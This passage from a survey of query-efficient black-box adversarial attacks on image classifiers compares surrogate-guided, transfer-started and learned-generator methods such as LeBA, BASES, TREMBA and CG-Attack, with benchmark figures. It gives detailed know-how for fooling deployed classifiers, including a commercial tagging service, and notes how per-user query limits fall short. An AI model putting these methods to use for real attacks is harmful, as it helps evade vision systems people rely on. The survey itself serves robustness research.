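| 2 | 18.0 | 4.9 | 43.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 3.7 | 37.9 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 34.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 32.2 | 3.5 |

The surrogates help most early in the attack. Much of the improvement from one surrogate to two comes from ConViT's similarity to the target, since ConViT alone reached 5.6 at 10,000 queries. Convolutional surrogates can still help against quite different models. Against CLIP set up as a 1,000-label classifier, a ResNet-50 prior raised the success rate at 10,000 queries from 19.4% to 51.4%, and using all five surrogates together raised it to 89.8%. The test used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly.

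Measured weights did not always beat hand-set ones. When all three methods attacked Swin with the same ResNet-50 surrogate, distortion after 2,000 queries was 20.4 for SQBA, 29.4 for the Biased Boundary Attack and 39.4 for Prior-OPT. SQBA was still ahead at 10,000 queries, with 7.6. Part of its lead probably comes from its first image, which it builds using the surrogate, whereas Prior-OPT started from the best of 100 random directions.

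### When a surrogate makes the attack worse

When Prior-OPT attacked ViT, a single ResNet-50 surrogate helped at first, but mean distortion after 10,000 queries was 5.20, worse than Sign-OPT's 4.57. With ConViT as the surrogate instead, it was 3.75. Under the l∞ norm, final distortion on ViT was lowest without a surrogate, at 0.064. It was 0.123 with ResNet-50 and 0.106 with ResNet-50 and ConViT together.

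The extra queries that Prior-OPT uses for binary searches can explain its l2 result. Prior-OPT needs 237 queries per estimate, so it makes about as many estimates in 10,000 queries as Sign-OPT makes in 8,400. Sign-OPT's distortion was 5.48 at 8,000 queries and 4.57 at 10,000, so it would have been about 5.3 at 8,400. Prior-OPT's distortion of 5.20 at 10,000 queries is what would be expected if the prior had become almost useless by the end.

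Targeted attacks show a larger gap. The table gives mean distortion after 20,000 queries.

| Attack | ViT | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.27 | 16.28 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 11.07 | 19.80 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 12.65 | 17.98 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, one surrogate | 8.05 | 11.66 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, two surrogates | 7.54 | 10.77 |

On GC ViT, another transformer, however, Prior-OPT with one surrogate ended with slightly lower distortion than Sign-OPT, 12.92 against 13.19, though its success rate was also slightly lower. Prior-OPT also led early in targeted attacks. On GC ViT with two surrogates, it succeeded on 24.7% of images within 5,000 queries, compared with 8.5% for Sign-OPT.

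Ma and colleagues suggest the same explanation for targeted attacks, that when α is small, binary searches gain too little for the number of queries they use. Prior-Sign-OPT succeeds with the same surrogates and without those searches, which fits this explanation. But the extra queries seem too few to account for the whole gap. On ViT, the delay they caused would have left Prior-OPT with a distortion of roughly 9.4, not 11.07. The formula also doesn't predict that adding a second surrogate would make the results worse, as it did on ViT.

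One possible cause is the substitute label, since a prior for the wrong class's boundary may be largely irrelevant to the attacker's goal. Another is that the theory covers only the accuracy of a single estimate. A more accurate estimate shortens the distance faster at that step, but it can lead the attack into a local minimum, a direction that no small turn improves. The reported results do not include α during the attacks, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

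The attack performs much worse without the random directions. In targeted attacks on GC ViT that used only ResNet-50's gradient, the distortion stayed at about 53 between 2,000 and 20,000 queries.

### Better search without a surrogate

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) improves the search instead of the gradient estimate. Its attack, ARS-OPT, accumulates past gradient estimates as momentum and estimates the next gradient at a point between the current direction and the momentum direction. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients in the same way as Prior-OPT. Versions marked S draw their random vectors on a 56-by-56 grid and enlarge them.

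In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, the best version used no surrogate.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT-S, one surrogate | 7.84 | 4.30 |
| PARS-OPT-S, two surrogates | 8.33 | 4.80 |

Xu and colleagues say the momentum makes the search more stable and less likely to get stuck in local minima. The low-resolution grid, like the tiles in P-RGF, reduces how much a surrogate can add. If the grid's 9,408 dimensions can represent half of the gradient's squared length, the break-even alignment for Prior-OPT's estimator rises from 0.013 to about 0.036.

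Surrogates remained useful in untargeted attacks, provided one of them suited the target. After 10,000 queries to Swin, PARS-OPT with ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates reached a distortion of 3.23, compared with 3.99 for ARS-OPT-S. With ResNet-50 alone, PARS-OPT reached 5.01.

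## Transferred starting points and surrogates corrected by queries

SQBA starts from an image built on a surrogate. An attacker can give almost any query-based attack the same advantage by computing a transfer image, testing it with one query, and searching from it only if the image fails.

### Checking the transfer image first

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya and colleagues made each transfer image with 100 steps of PGD on the summed loss of several surrogates. If the image failed to fool the target, they used it as the starting point for a score-based attack, either NES or AutoZOOM, which both estimate gradients. The perturbation budget still limited the distance from the original image, not from the transfer image.

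The table gives average NES queries per successful image in targeted attacks. Each attack aimed at a label that the target considered very unlikely.

| Images | Transferred at once | All images, original start | All images, transferred start | Failed transfers only, original start | Failed transfers only, transferred start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 | 1,632 | 934 |
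| ImageNet | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 19,030 | 14,939 |

If a share p of the images transfers and the search takes m queries on average for the rest, the average cost is

1 + (1 − p)·m

A surrogate can therefore help by raising p or lowering m. On CIFAR-10, about two thirds of the saving came from images that transferred at once. On ImageNet, so few images transferred that about nine tenths of the saving came from better starting points. Checking whether an image transfers takes only one query. When a search takes 18,797 queries, this check lowers the average number of queries if more than one image in 18,797 transfers, even if the images that fail to transfer are no better as starting points than the originals.

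Adversarial images that were made on surrogate models but failed to fool the target were still usually better starting points for a query attack than the original images, at least when the surrogates suited the target. On ordinary MNIST classifiers, the original was the better starting point for at most 28 of 1,000 images. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, starting from the transferred images reduced the queries AutoZOOM needed by only 3.8% with ordinary surrogates, but by 20.5% with adversarially trained ones.

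### Two groups of images behind one average

In *SoK*, Suya and colleagues later applied the same idea to Square Attack. They compared the resulting attack, Hybrid-Square, with ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from surrogates. Both attacks used four surrogates.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

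Probably very few images took close to 117 queries. If Square Attack needed 2,317 queries for each failed transfer, the formula above implies that about 95% of the images transferred on the first query. If the better starting point halved that number, the share would be about 90%. In either case, most images took one query and a small minority took a thousand or more.

A similar test in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* shows this split. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, 75.5% of images transferred on the first query. Square Attack then solved only 33.9% of the others within 500 queries, and those successes took 238 queries on average. The average across all successful attacks was 24.5 queries, which is typical of neither group. It also excludes the 16% of images that were never solved, and counting those at 500 queries each would raise the average to about 100.

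An attacker who must alter one particular image therefore learns little from the average. The useful numbers are the chance that the first query succeeds and the number of queries the search needs if it fails.

### Ranking images by expected cost

An attacker who needs some adversarial images but doesn't care which ones can start with the easy ones. In the ImageNet test from *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, the cheapest tenth of the failed transfers took an average of 1,522 NES queries, compared with 14,828 for the whole set. The difficulty is identifying those images in advance. Suya and colleagues ranked them in two phases:

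1. Before querying, sort the transfer images by how many surrogates they fool. Among images that fool the same number, put those that took the fewest PGD steps first. Check each image on the target in that order.
2. Sort the failures by the target's loss at the transfer image, with those closest to success first, and run the search in that order.

The second ranking needs no extra queries because the check has already returned the target's scores.

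Suya and colleagues tested the rankings with 1,000 images against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. With ordinary surrogates, about 101 images transferred. Finding the first ten of these took 20 queries in ranked order and 101 in random order. Ten more successes, which required a search, took 1,248 queries with images ranked by the target's loss, 3,465 with images ranked by PGD steps, and 26,336 in random order.

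Ranking by the target's loss worked less well without transfer images. When AutoZOOM started from the original ImageNet photographs, the first success took 32,490 queries in ranked order and 22,178 in random order. With transferred starts and both rankings, the first success took 28 queries. Suya and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classifiers fit natural photographs too closely for the loss on them to predict how many queries an attack will need.

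### A starting perturbation from CLIP

A good starting point can also help when the target returns only labels. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built such a starting point in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, using CLIP and a public image collection instead of a surrogate trained for the target's task. Their attack, UnivIntruder, computes a single perturbation for each chosen label and adds it to every image. The attacker must know the target's label names.

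Let E_I be CLIP's image encoder and E_T its text encoder. For a clean image x with label y, a perturbed copy x̂ and a chosen label t, the attack compares two directions:

E_I(x̂) − E_I(x) and E_T(t) − E_T(y)

The attack compares the change that the perturbation makes to the image's features with the change in meaning from the old label to the new one. It adjusts the perturbation so that these two directions match more closely for the target label t than for any other label. Subtracting the clean image's features reduces the influence of the particular public images used. Random changes in scale, rotation and position keep the perturbation from depending on exact pixel positions.

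Xu and colleagues used this perturbation to start SignFlip, a label-only attack that randomly reverses the signs of some entries in the perturbation. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an l∞ budget of 16/255, the average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images took no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. A limit of 100 queries per user would therefore stop many of these attacks, but not the half that took 12 or fewer.

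### LeBA: fitting the surrogate to the target's answers

A transferred starting point uses the surrogate once, but the search that follows produces data that could improve the surrogate. LeBA, by Yang and colleagues, uses this data to retrain the surrogate during the attack. It otherwise works like SimBA++, running a ten-step transfer attack every 20 iterations and SimBA steps in between.

Suppose a SimBA step changes the image by Δ, and the target's probability for the correct label goes from P to P′. For a small step, the change in the logarithm of this probability approximates the target's slope along Δ. The surrogate predicts a change of g_S·Δ, where g_S is the gradient of the logarithm of its own probability, S. LeBA adjusts the surrogate's parameters to reduce two errors:

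(g_S·Δ − γ(log P′ − log P))² and (S − P)²

The first error compares slopes, and the second compares probabilities. The factor γ, which the attack estimates from recent queries, accounts for one network being generally more sensitive than the other. Because the first error contains a gradient, training has to differentiate through the surrogate twice. LeBA updates the surrogate after every 24 recorded queries.

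For example, if a step lowers the target's probability from 0.80 to 0.76, the logarithm changes by −0.051. If the surrogate predicted −0.010 and γ is 1, training makes the surrogate's slope along Δ steeper. The step gives direct information about only one direction in an input with 268,203 values, so a useful correction must also carry over to other directions and images.

Yang and colleagues tested untargeted l2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, with success rates in brackets.

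| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 352 (99.4%) | 401 (99.8%) | 142 (100%) | 476 (98.3%) |
| SimBA+ (no transfer steps) | 725 (98.2%) | 717 (99.7%) | 366 (100%) | 946 (96.8%) |
| SimBA++ | 296 (99.2%) | 187 (99.9%) | 166 (99.9%) | 420 (98.3%) |
| LeBA | 244 (99.4%) | 179 (99.9%) | 146 (99.9%) | 347 (98.7%) |

Transfer steps saved far more queries than retraining did. On Inception-v3, they cut the average by 59%, and retraining cut the remainder by 18%. On ResNet-50, which is closely related to the surrogate, retraining saved only 5%. In a test on defended models, the first transfer step alone succeeded on about half of the images, so these averages also combine images that needed only that step with the rest.

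Matching slopes reduced queries more than matching probabilities. On Inception-v3, LeBA averaged 258 queries when it retrained the surrogate on only the slope error, and 277 on only the probability error. Retraining did not reduce queries for every surrogate, however. With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-152, LeBA and SimBA++ both averaged about 337 queries, although LeBA succeeded slightly more often.

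### BASES: changing a few weights instead of a network

BASES leaves the surrogates' parameters alone and changes only how much each surrogate counts in the ensemble. It has an inner loop that builds an image and an outer loop that adjusts the weights:

1. Give all N surrogates equal weight. Run ten steps of PGD on the weighted sum of their losses and query the target with the result.
2. If the attack fails, choose one surrogate. Make one copy of the weights with that surrogate's weight raised by η and another with it lowered by η. Rescale each copy so that its weights add up to 1.
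3. Run PGD with each copy and query the target with both images.
4. Keep the weights and perturbation that give the lower target loss. Return to step 2 with another surrogate.

In the main experiments, N was 20 and η was 0.005, a tenth of the average weight. Each update takes two queries, and either can end the attack.

In this example, an attacker uses surrogates A, B and C for a targeted attack on a three-pixel image. For simplicity, PGD takes one full-budget step from the original image, and η is 0.1. The attacker wants to lower each surrogate's loss, and the table gives the gradients of these losses.

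| Surrogate | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 5 | 2 |
| B | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 1 |

With equal weights, the average gradient is (−3, −0.33, 2). PGD moves each pixel against the sign of its gradient, so it raises pixels 1 and 2 by ε and lowers pixel 3 by ε. Suppose the target's loss is then

6 − d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃

where each d is +1 for a raised pixel and −1 for a lowered one. The first query returns a loss of 7. The attack succeeds only when the loss falls below zero, so BASES tries changing A's weight.

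| Weights for A, B and C | Weighted gradient | Pixel changes | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.394, 0.303, 0.303 | (−3.09, 0.15, 2.00) | up, down, down | 1 |
| 0.259, 0.370, 0.370 | (−2.89, −0.93, 2.00) | up, up, down | 7 |

BASES keeps the first set of weights and adjusts B's weight next. The surrogates produced the same change for pixels 1 and 3, so the new weights changed only pixel 2. If all the surrogates produce the same wrong change, no weighting can fix it, so the ensemble needs varied surrogates.

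### Results for BASES

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* compares targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like images with an l∞ budget of 16/255. All three attacks in the table used the same 20 surrogates, with a limit of 50 queries for BASES and 500 for the others. The table gives the average number of queries for each attack, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
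|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, then Square Attack | 34.1 (64.7%) | 24.5 (83.8%) | 24.7 (84.3%) |
| GFCS | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| BASES | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |

In untargeted attacks, BASES averaged 1.2 queries and succeeded on at least 99.8% of images.

Much of this success comes from the first query, which uses equal weights. On VGG-19, it succeeded on 54% of images, and later queries raised the total to 96%. Square Attack searches the pixels of a failed image, whereas BASES searches 20 weights that each affect the whole perturbation. In a separate test, the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights worked about as well as changing one weight at a time, so a more accurate gradient estimate would probably help little.

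Some of the improvement may come from running PGD for longer. BASES keeps the better perturbation after each update, and its PGD routine can start from an existing perturbation, so later images may benefit from many more than ten steps. *SoK* found that most of the targeted transfer attacks it tested kept improving beyond the usual 40 iterations. Running the same number of PGD steps with fixed weights would separate the effect of longer optimization from that of changing the weights.

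BASES needs scores to choose between weights, but an attacker can adapt it to label-only targets by running the weight search on another model first. In one test, the attacker ran the search against VGG-19, saved every perturbation in order, and submitted them to the real target until one worked. This fooled five of six models on nearly every image. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L-16, success rose from 18% with the first perturbation to 63% with the full sequence. Most of the surrogates were convolutional, so the ensemble contained little information about transformers.

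### When correction repays its queries

For a single image, adjusting a few weights is better. BASES adjusts only 20 numbers, and each query also tests a complete adversarial image. ResNet-152, the surrogate in LeBA's main tests, has tens of millions of parameters, and a few dozen query results are too few to determine them. BASES is slow, though. With 20 surrogates, preparing one query took about 18 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, so using all 50 queries would take about 15 minutes.

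Retraining a whole network makes more sense when the attacker has many images. After LeBA had attacked 1,000 images, Yang and colleagues froze its surrogate and used it on 1,000 new ones. Attacks with this surrogate averaged 151 queries on Inception-v3, down from 183 with the original surrogate, and 96 on VGG-16, down from 99.

Even the larger reduction in queries would not justify making queries just to train the surrogate. LeBA used about 300,000 queries on the first 1,000 images, including about 60,000 on the few attacks that failed. At 32 fewer queries per image, it would take about 9,400 more images to offset that number. Retraining was worthwhile because the attacker had to make those queries anyway, whereas substitute training uses thousands of queries before the first attack.

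Suya and colleagues also tried retraining their surrogates on images from earlier searches, with the target's labels. This retraining can make a surrogate worse, even though it needs no new queries. The table shows the results of combining it with transferred starting points and AutoZOOM.

| Target | Transfer rate, fixed surrogates | Transfer rate, retrained | Queries, fixed surrogates | Queries, retrained |
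|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 74.7% | 282 | 194 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 19.7% | 276 | 459 |

Suya and colleagues suspect that the search images were too similar to train a good CIFAR-10 model. The training set began with only 1,000 ordinary images and then filled with slightly altered copies, so the surrogates may also have lost some of what they had learned. LeBA also trains on similar images, but it fits the target's gradients as well, which may be why its updates helped. An attacker can guard against this damage by keeping a copy of the original surrogate and comparing how often adversarial images made with each version transfer.

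Changing the ensemble weights is less risky because each surrogate stays intact, but it can't add information that is missing from every surrogate. In *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), BASES attacked the most robust models tested and succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinary surrogates and 12.55% with robust ones.

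## Generators and search rules learned from surrogates before the attack

LeBA retrains its surrogate during the attack, so learning about the target uses up queries. An attacker can do much of the learning beforehand by running many trial attacks on surrogates and training a network on the results. Depending on the method, the network produces perturbations, predicts gradients or imitates the target's outputs. Training it takes computation but no queries to the target, and the attacker can reuse the network on any number of images.

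### TREMBA: searching over a short code

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, introduced TREMBA, which trains a network in two halves. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short code z = E(x), and the decoder D expands the code into a perturbation:

δ = ε·tanh(D(z))

The tanh function keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so the perturbation stays within the l∞ budget. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the perturbations fool the surrogates by a wide margin. The attacker first tests the perturbation decoded from E(x) on the target. If it fails, NES searches over codes. It decodes 20 random variations of z, queries the target with each result, and moves z toward the better ones.

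For a 224 × 224 RGB image, the code has 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 numbers, 96 times fewer than the 150,528 pixel values. By the formula for random directions, 20 probes give a gradient estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.11 over codes and 0.012 over pixels.

TREMBA's decoder has learned which patterns fool classifiers. When the target label was "tench", a kind of fish, its perturbations looked like fish scales. AutoZOOM can also search through a decoder, but one trained only to reconstruct images. In Huang and Zhang's targeted tests, AutoZOOM succeeded on 26% to 32% of images, while TREMBA succeeded on at least 96%. Shrinking AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers made it worse, so a short code is not enough by itself.

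The table gives average queries for that label, with success rates in brackets. The surrogates were VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, the l∞ budget was 0.031 and the query limit was 50,000. If a method succeeded on fewer images than the best one, its average counts each image in the shortfall as 50,000 queries.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
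| NES | 12,283 (94.9%) | 14,418 (93.9%) | 12,538 (95.7%) | 10,276 (97.8%) |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 2,262 (98.1%) | 6,309 (93.6%) | 7,263 (94.7%) | 10,048 (91.6%) |
| TREMBA | 853 (98.5%) | 1,206 (96.4%) | 1,124 (98.5%) | 1,210 (99.2%) |

P-RGF needed more than four times as many queries on MobileNetV2 as on VGG-19, which closely resembles one of the surrogates. TREMBA needed only 42% more on MobileNetV2 than on VGG-19, so its decoder's patterns seem to depend less on the surrogates' architecture than the surrogates' gradients do.

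### CG-Attack: keeping part of a learned distribution

TREMBA never changes its decoder, so a perturbation that the decoder cannot produce is out of reach. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, used a conditional flow instead. A flow turns random noise into a sample through a series of invertible steps, and this one also takes the image as input. Since the steps are invertible, every perturbation in the low-frequency space that the attack searches corresponds to some noise vector. The flow g has parameters φ and computes

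δ = g(μ + σ⊙z₀; x, φ)

where z₀ is standard Gaussian noise, and μ and σ shift and stretch it.

Feng and colleagues train the flow to match the distribution

P(δ | x) ∝ exp(−λ·max(0, margin))

over perturbations within the budget, where the margin comes from the surrogate and λ is a positive constant. All successful perturbations are equally likely, and a failure is less likely the further it is from success. Training uses random perturbations scored by the surrogate, so it doesn't require running a full attack for every training image.

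When attacking the target, the attacker keeps φ fixed and refits μ and σ with an evolution strategy. This method samples a batch of perturbations, queries the target with them and shifts the distribution toward the most effective ones. Suppose that, for one photograph, the first noise value controls stripes in the perturbation and the second controls spots. If stripes fool the surrogates, training might set μ to (2, 0). If spots work better on the target, the attacker can use the query results to move μ toward (0, 2) without retraining the flow.

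Feng and colleagues attacked each of four classifiers per dataset, using the other three as surrogates. On ten ImageNet classes, untargeted attacks averaged 77 to 210 queries, compared with 219 to 316 for SignHunter, the best attack without a surrogate in that test. On CIFAR-10, the median for every target was one query, so the first sample fooled the target on at least half of the images. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 averaged 651 to 861 queries when the chosen label was "airplane".

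### MCG: training across many images

MCG, short for meta conditional generator, uses the same kind of flow but trains it by meta-learning, which looks for parameters that adapt quickly to a new task. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, treat the attack on each image as one task. After some initial training on PGD perturbations, they repeatedly pick 16 images, copy the generator for each and train each copy for four steps to fool the surrogate on its own image. The shared parameters then move toward the average of the copies:

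φ ← φ + β·(1/16)·Σᵢ(φᵢ − φ)

where φᵢ are the parameters of copy i and β sets the step size.

During the attack, MCG adapts at two levels. At the model level, the attacker retrains the surrogate's last three layers on the target's scores for earlier images and for the current unaltered image. At the example level, the attacker uses the updated surrogate to tune the generator to the current image. An ordinary query-based attack, such as Square Attack, then starts from the generator's perturbation.

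The table shows how often the first perturbation fooled the target as Yin and colleagues added each part, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Generator | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow trained only on PGD perturbations | 35.2% | 46.1% |
| After meta-training | 56.8% | 70.0% |
| Also tuned to each image | 57.9% | 70.4% |
| Also with the surrogate updated | 60.1% | 71.3% |

Almost all the improvement comes from training across many images beforehand, and the two kinds of adaptation together add only one to three percentage points. The meta-trained generator also transferred to ResNet-18 better than running PGD on the surrogate separately for each image, which fooled ResNet-18 on 35.5% of images. Against the surrogate itself, PGD succeeded on every image and the generator on only 74%. The generator apparently trades some success on the surrogate for perturbations that depend less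 on that model's quirks.

When Square Attack started from MCG's perturbations, its average query count on four ImageNet classifiers fell from 73–211 to 25–124. For targeted attacks, the average fell proportionally less, from 1,098–1,789 to 784–1,455.

### Meta Attack: predicting the gradient

A learned network can also guide the search instead of producing perturbations. *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains an autoencoder to predict the gradient of a classifier's loss from an image. The autoencoder learns from the surrogates' gradients at 10,000 images, with each surrogate treated as a separate task. Every few steps of the attack, the attacker uses ZOO's method to measure the slope of the target's loss at selected pixel coordinates, then fine-tunes the autoencoder on these slopes. In between, the attack follows the predicted gradient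 without querying the target to estimate it.

Du and colleagues measured 500 coordinates per update on colour images, which takes 1,000 queries. Their untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 averaged 1,583 queries with a 94% success rate, while ZOO averaged 8,192 queries with a 100% success rate. In targeted attacks on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, their method averaged about 12,000 queries and succeeded on only 54% of images.

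Much of the reduction in queries compared with ZOO doesn't depend on surrogates. An autoencoder with random starting weights, fine-tuned in the same way, also succeeded on many images, and meta-training reduced the number of queries by about 30%. On MNIST, the random autoencoder needed 1,721 queries and the meta-trained one needed 1,103. An autoencoder trained on a single surrogate without meta-learning needed 1,899, although it succeeded more often than the random one.

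### Simulator Attack: imitating an unfamiliar model

Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, trained a network to imitate a new classifier after seeing only a few of its answers. They ran the bandit attack on 14 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on 16 for TinyImageNet, recording 100 pairs of queries from each attack. Training repeats three operations:

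1. Fit a copy of the simulator to the first 50 pairs from one attack.
2. Measure how well the copy predicts the network's scores on the last 50 pairs.
3. Change the simulator's starting parameters to reduce that error, averaged over 30 attacks.

In a real attack, the attacker sends the first ten pairs to the target and fine-tunes the simulator on the target's outputs. After that, the attacker sends only every fifth pair to the target and the rest to the simulator.

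On CIFAR-10, this cut the average number of queries for untargeted l2 attacks from 66–151 to 34–92, and every attack succeeded. On TinyImageNet, the average fell by 13% to 21% under the l∞ norm. No average in the paper's tables fell by as much as 60%, although Ma and colleagues describe the reduction as several orders of magnitude.

Training on other networks again accounts for only part of the reduction in queries. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, the bandit attack averaged 151 queries. Adding an untrained simulator reduced the average to 105, compared with 102 for a simulator trained without meta-learning and 92 for the full method. An untrained simulator probably helps because the image keeps moving along the accumulated gradient estimate between queries to the target, even if the simulator's outputs are poor.

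Ma and colleagues also tested Meta Attack, which used 1,611 to 2,359 queries in the same CIFAR-10 tests, far more than the bandit attack. Du and colleagues had found that the bandit attack needed more queries than Meta Attack, averaging 4,491 on CIFAR-10. Perturbation size may explain the disagreement. Du and colleagues' perturbations had an average l2 length of about 0.34, while Ma and colleagues allowed up to 4.6. The bandit attack seems to benefit much more than Meta Attack from the larger limit.

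### AdvFlow: a prior from images alone

*AdvFlow* (2020) also searches through a flow, but this flow was trained to model ordinary images, not to fool a classifier. The attacker runs the flow backwards to find the clean image's code, adds random changes to the code and decodes the results. The attacker then clips these images to the budget, queries the target with them and updates the change to the code as in NES. The code has as many dimensions as the image, so unlike TREMBA, AdvFlow does not shrink the search space. Its prior is that small changes to the code give natural-looking images.

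In Yin and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet tests, AdvFlow averaged 579 to 938 queries, while CG-Attack starting from MCG's generator averaged 69 to 271. As in the earlier comparison of these attacks, surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

### Training cost and savings per image

The table gives the main requirements and results of each method. The tests differ in dataset, perturbation budget and choice of images, so the query counts cannot be used to rank the methods.

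| Attack | Surrogates | Training | Test | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 4 | 500 passes over 49,000 images | ImageNet, targeted | 50,000 | 96–99% | 853–1,210 |
| CG-Attack | 3 | Flow fitted to scored random perturbations | ImageNet, untargeted | 10,000 | 97–100% | 77–210 |
| MCG with Square Attack | 1 | 10 passes over PGD perturbations, then meta-training | ImageNet, untargeted | 10,000 | 100% | 25–124 |
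| Meta Attack | 3 | Gradients at 10,000 images | TinyImageNet, untargeted | None stated | 99% | 3,268–3,278 |
| Simulator Attack | 16 | 72 hours on one V100 graphics card | TinyImageNet, untargeted | 10,000 | 97–99% | 811–1,445 |
| AdvFlow | None | Flow fitted to ordinary images | ImageNet, untargeted | 10,000 | 97–100% | 579–938 |

Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many images the attacker has and how many queries training saves on each. Compared with P-RGF from a transferred start, TREMBA saved about 1,400 to 8,800 queries per image. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, that is $3 to $21 per image, so the savings on even a modest number of images could cover the cost of a long training run. In the CIFAR-10 test above, training the simulator saved 13 queries per image compared with leaving it untrained, or about three cents.

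For targeted attacks, TREMBA also needs a separate generator for each chosen label, so an attacker who wants many labels has to repeat the training for each. Huang and Zhang suggest that one generator could take the label as an input, but they did not build it. Generators trained with a perturbation budget of 0.031 did not need retraining to work at 0.05, where targeted attacks averaged only 224 to 443 queries.

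### When the target differs from the surrogates

Yin and colleagues retrained TREMBA with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate and ran targeted attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Wide ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 81.4% | 91.1% | 60.2% | 13.3% |
| AdvFlow | 83.8% | 81.6% | 61.4% | 81.8% |
| CG-Attack with MCG | 98.0% | 91.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% |

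AdvFlow did about as well on Inception-v3 as on ResNet-18, so Inception-v3 was not an unusually hard target. TREMBA's fixed decoder had probably learned patterns that do not affect Inception-v3, and no search over codes could replace them. More varied surrogates reduce this risk, and Huang and Zhang found that TREMBA transferred better as they added networks to the ensemble. CG-Attack remained effective with the same single surrogate, possibly because it can adjust its distribution after each batch of queries.

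A separate problem arises when surrogates and targets are trained on different data. Feng and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and trained the surrogates on one group and the targets on the other. They concluded that the split did not significantly weaken CG-Attack, whose success rate stayed above 98%. But its average query count over the four targets rose from 53 to 121, while the average for SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, fell from 189 to 149, presumably because the five-class targets were easier to fool. As a result, CG-Attack needed only 19% fewer queries than SignHunter, down from 72% fewer.

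MCG lost a similar share of its advantage when the surrogate and target had separate classes. It cut Square Attack's queries on ImageNet by 10% to 24%, compared with 41% to 70% when the classes were the same. With separate classes, it also raised SignHunter's average on ResNet-18 from 142 queries to 161.

Meta Attack was less affected by a mismatch in training data. When Du and colleagues attacked TinyImageNet classifiers using an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks needed only 8% to 11% more queries than with one trained on TinyImageNet. Meta Attack relies heavily on gradients measured on the target, so a poor prior hurts it less.

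Learned generators can still help against a commercial system with unfamiliar labels. Feng and colleagues attacked Imagga, an image-tagging service that recognizes more than 3,000 kinds of object. They tried to remove the top three tags from each of 20 photographs within 500 queries per photograph. CG-Attack succeeded on 17 photographs, TREMBA on 13, P-RGF on nine and AdvFlow on seven. In Yin and colleagues' test on 100 photographs, CG-Attack succeeded on 74, and starting from MCG's generator raised this to 81.

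## Comparisons on equal terms, robust targets and defences

The query counts so far come from tests with different images, perturbation budgets and surrogates, so most of them cannot be used to rank the attacks. Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to make such rankings possible. The 2025 version implements 59 attacks in shared code, so that any two differ only in the steps that define them.

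### One test for 59 attacks

Thirty of the attacks are transfer-based and 29 are query-based. Of the query-based attacks, 16 use scores and 13 use only labels. Each attack runs in targeted and untargeted form and under both the l2 and l∞ norms. The query-based tests on ImageNet use 1,000 images, one per label, with an l∞ budget of 0.03 or an l2 budget of 3. An untargeted attack gets 10,000 queries per image and a targeted attack gets 100,000.

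Zheng and colleagues count 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack on one model in one setting. Transfer attacks account for 13,332 of them, so the rankings of query-based attacks come from the other 1,618.

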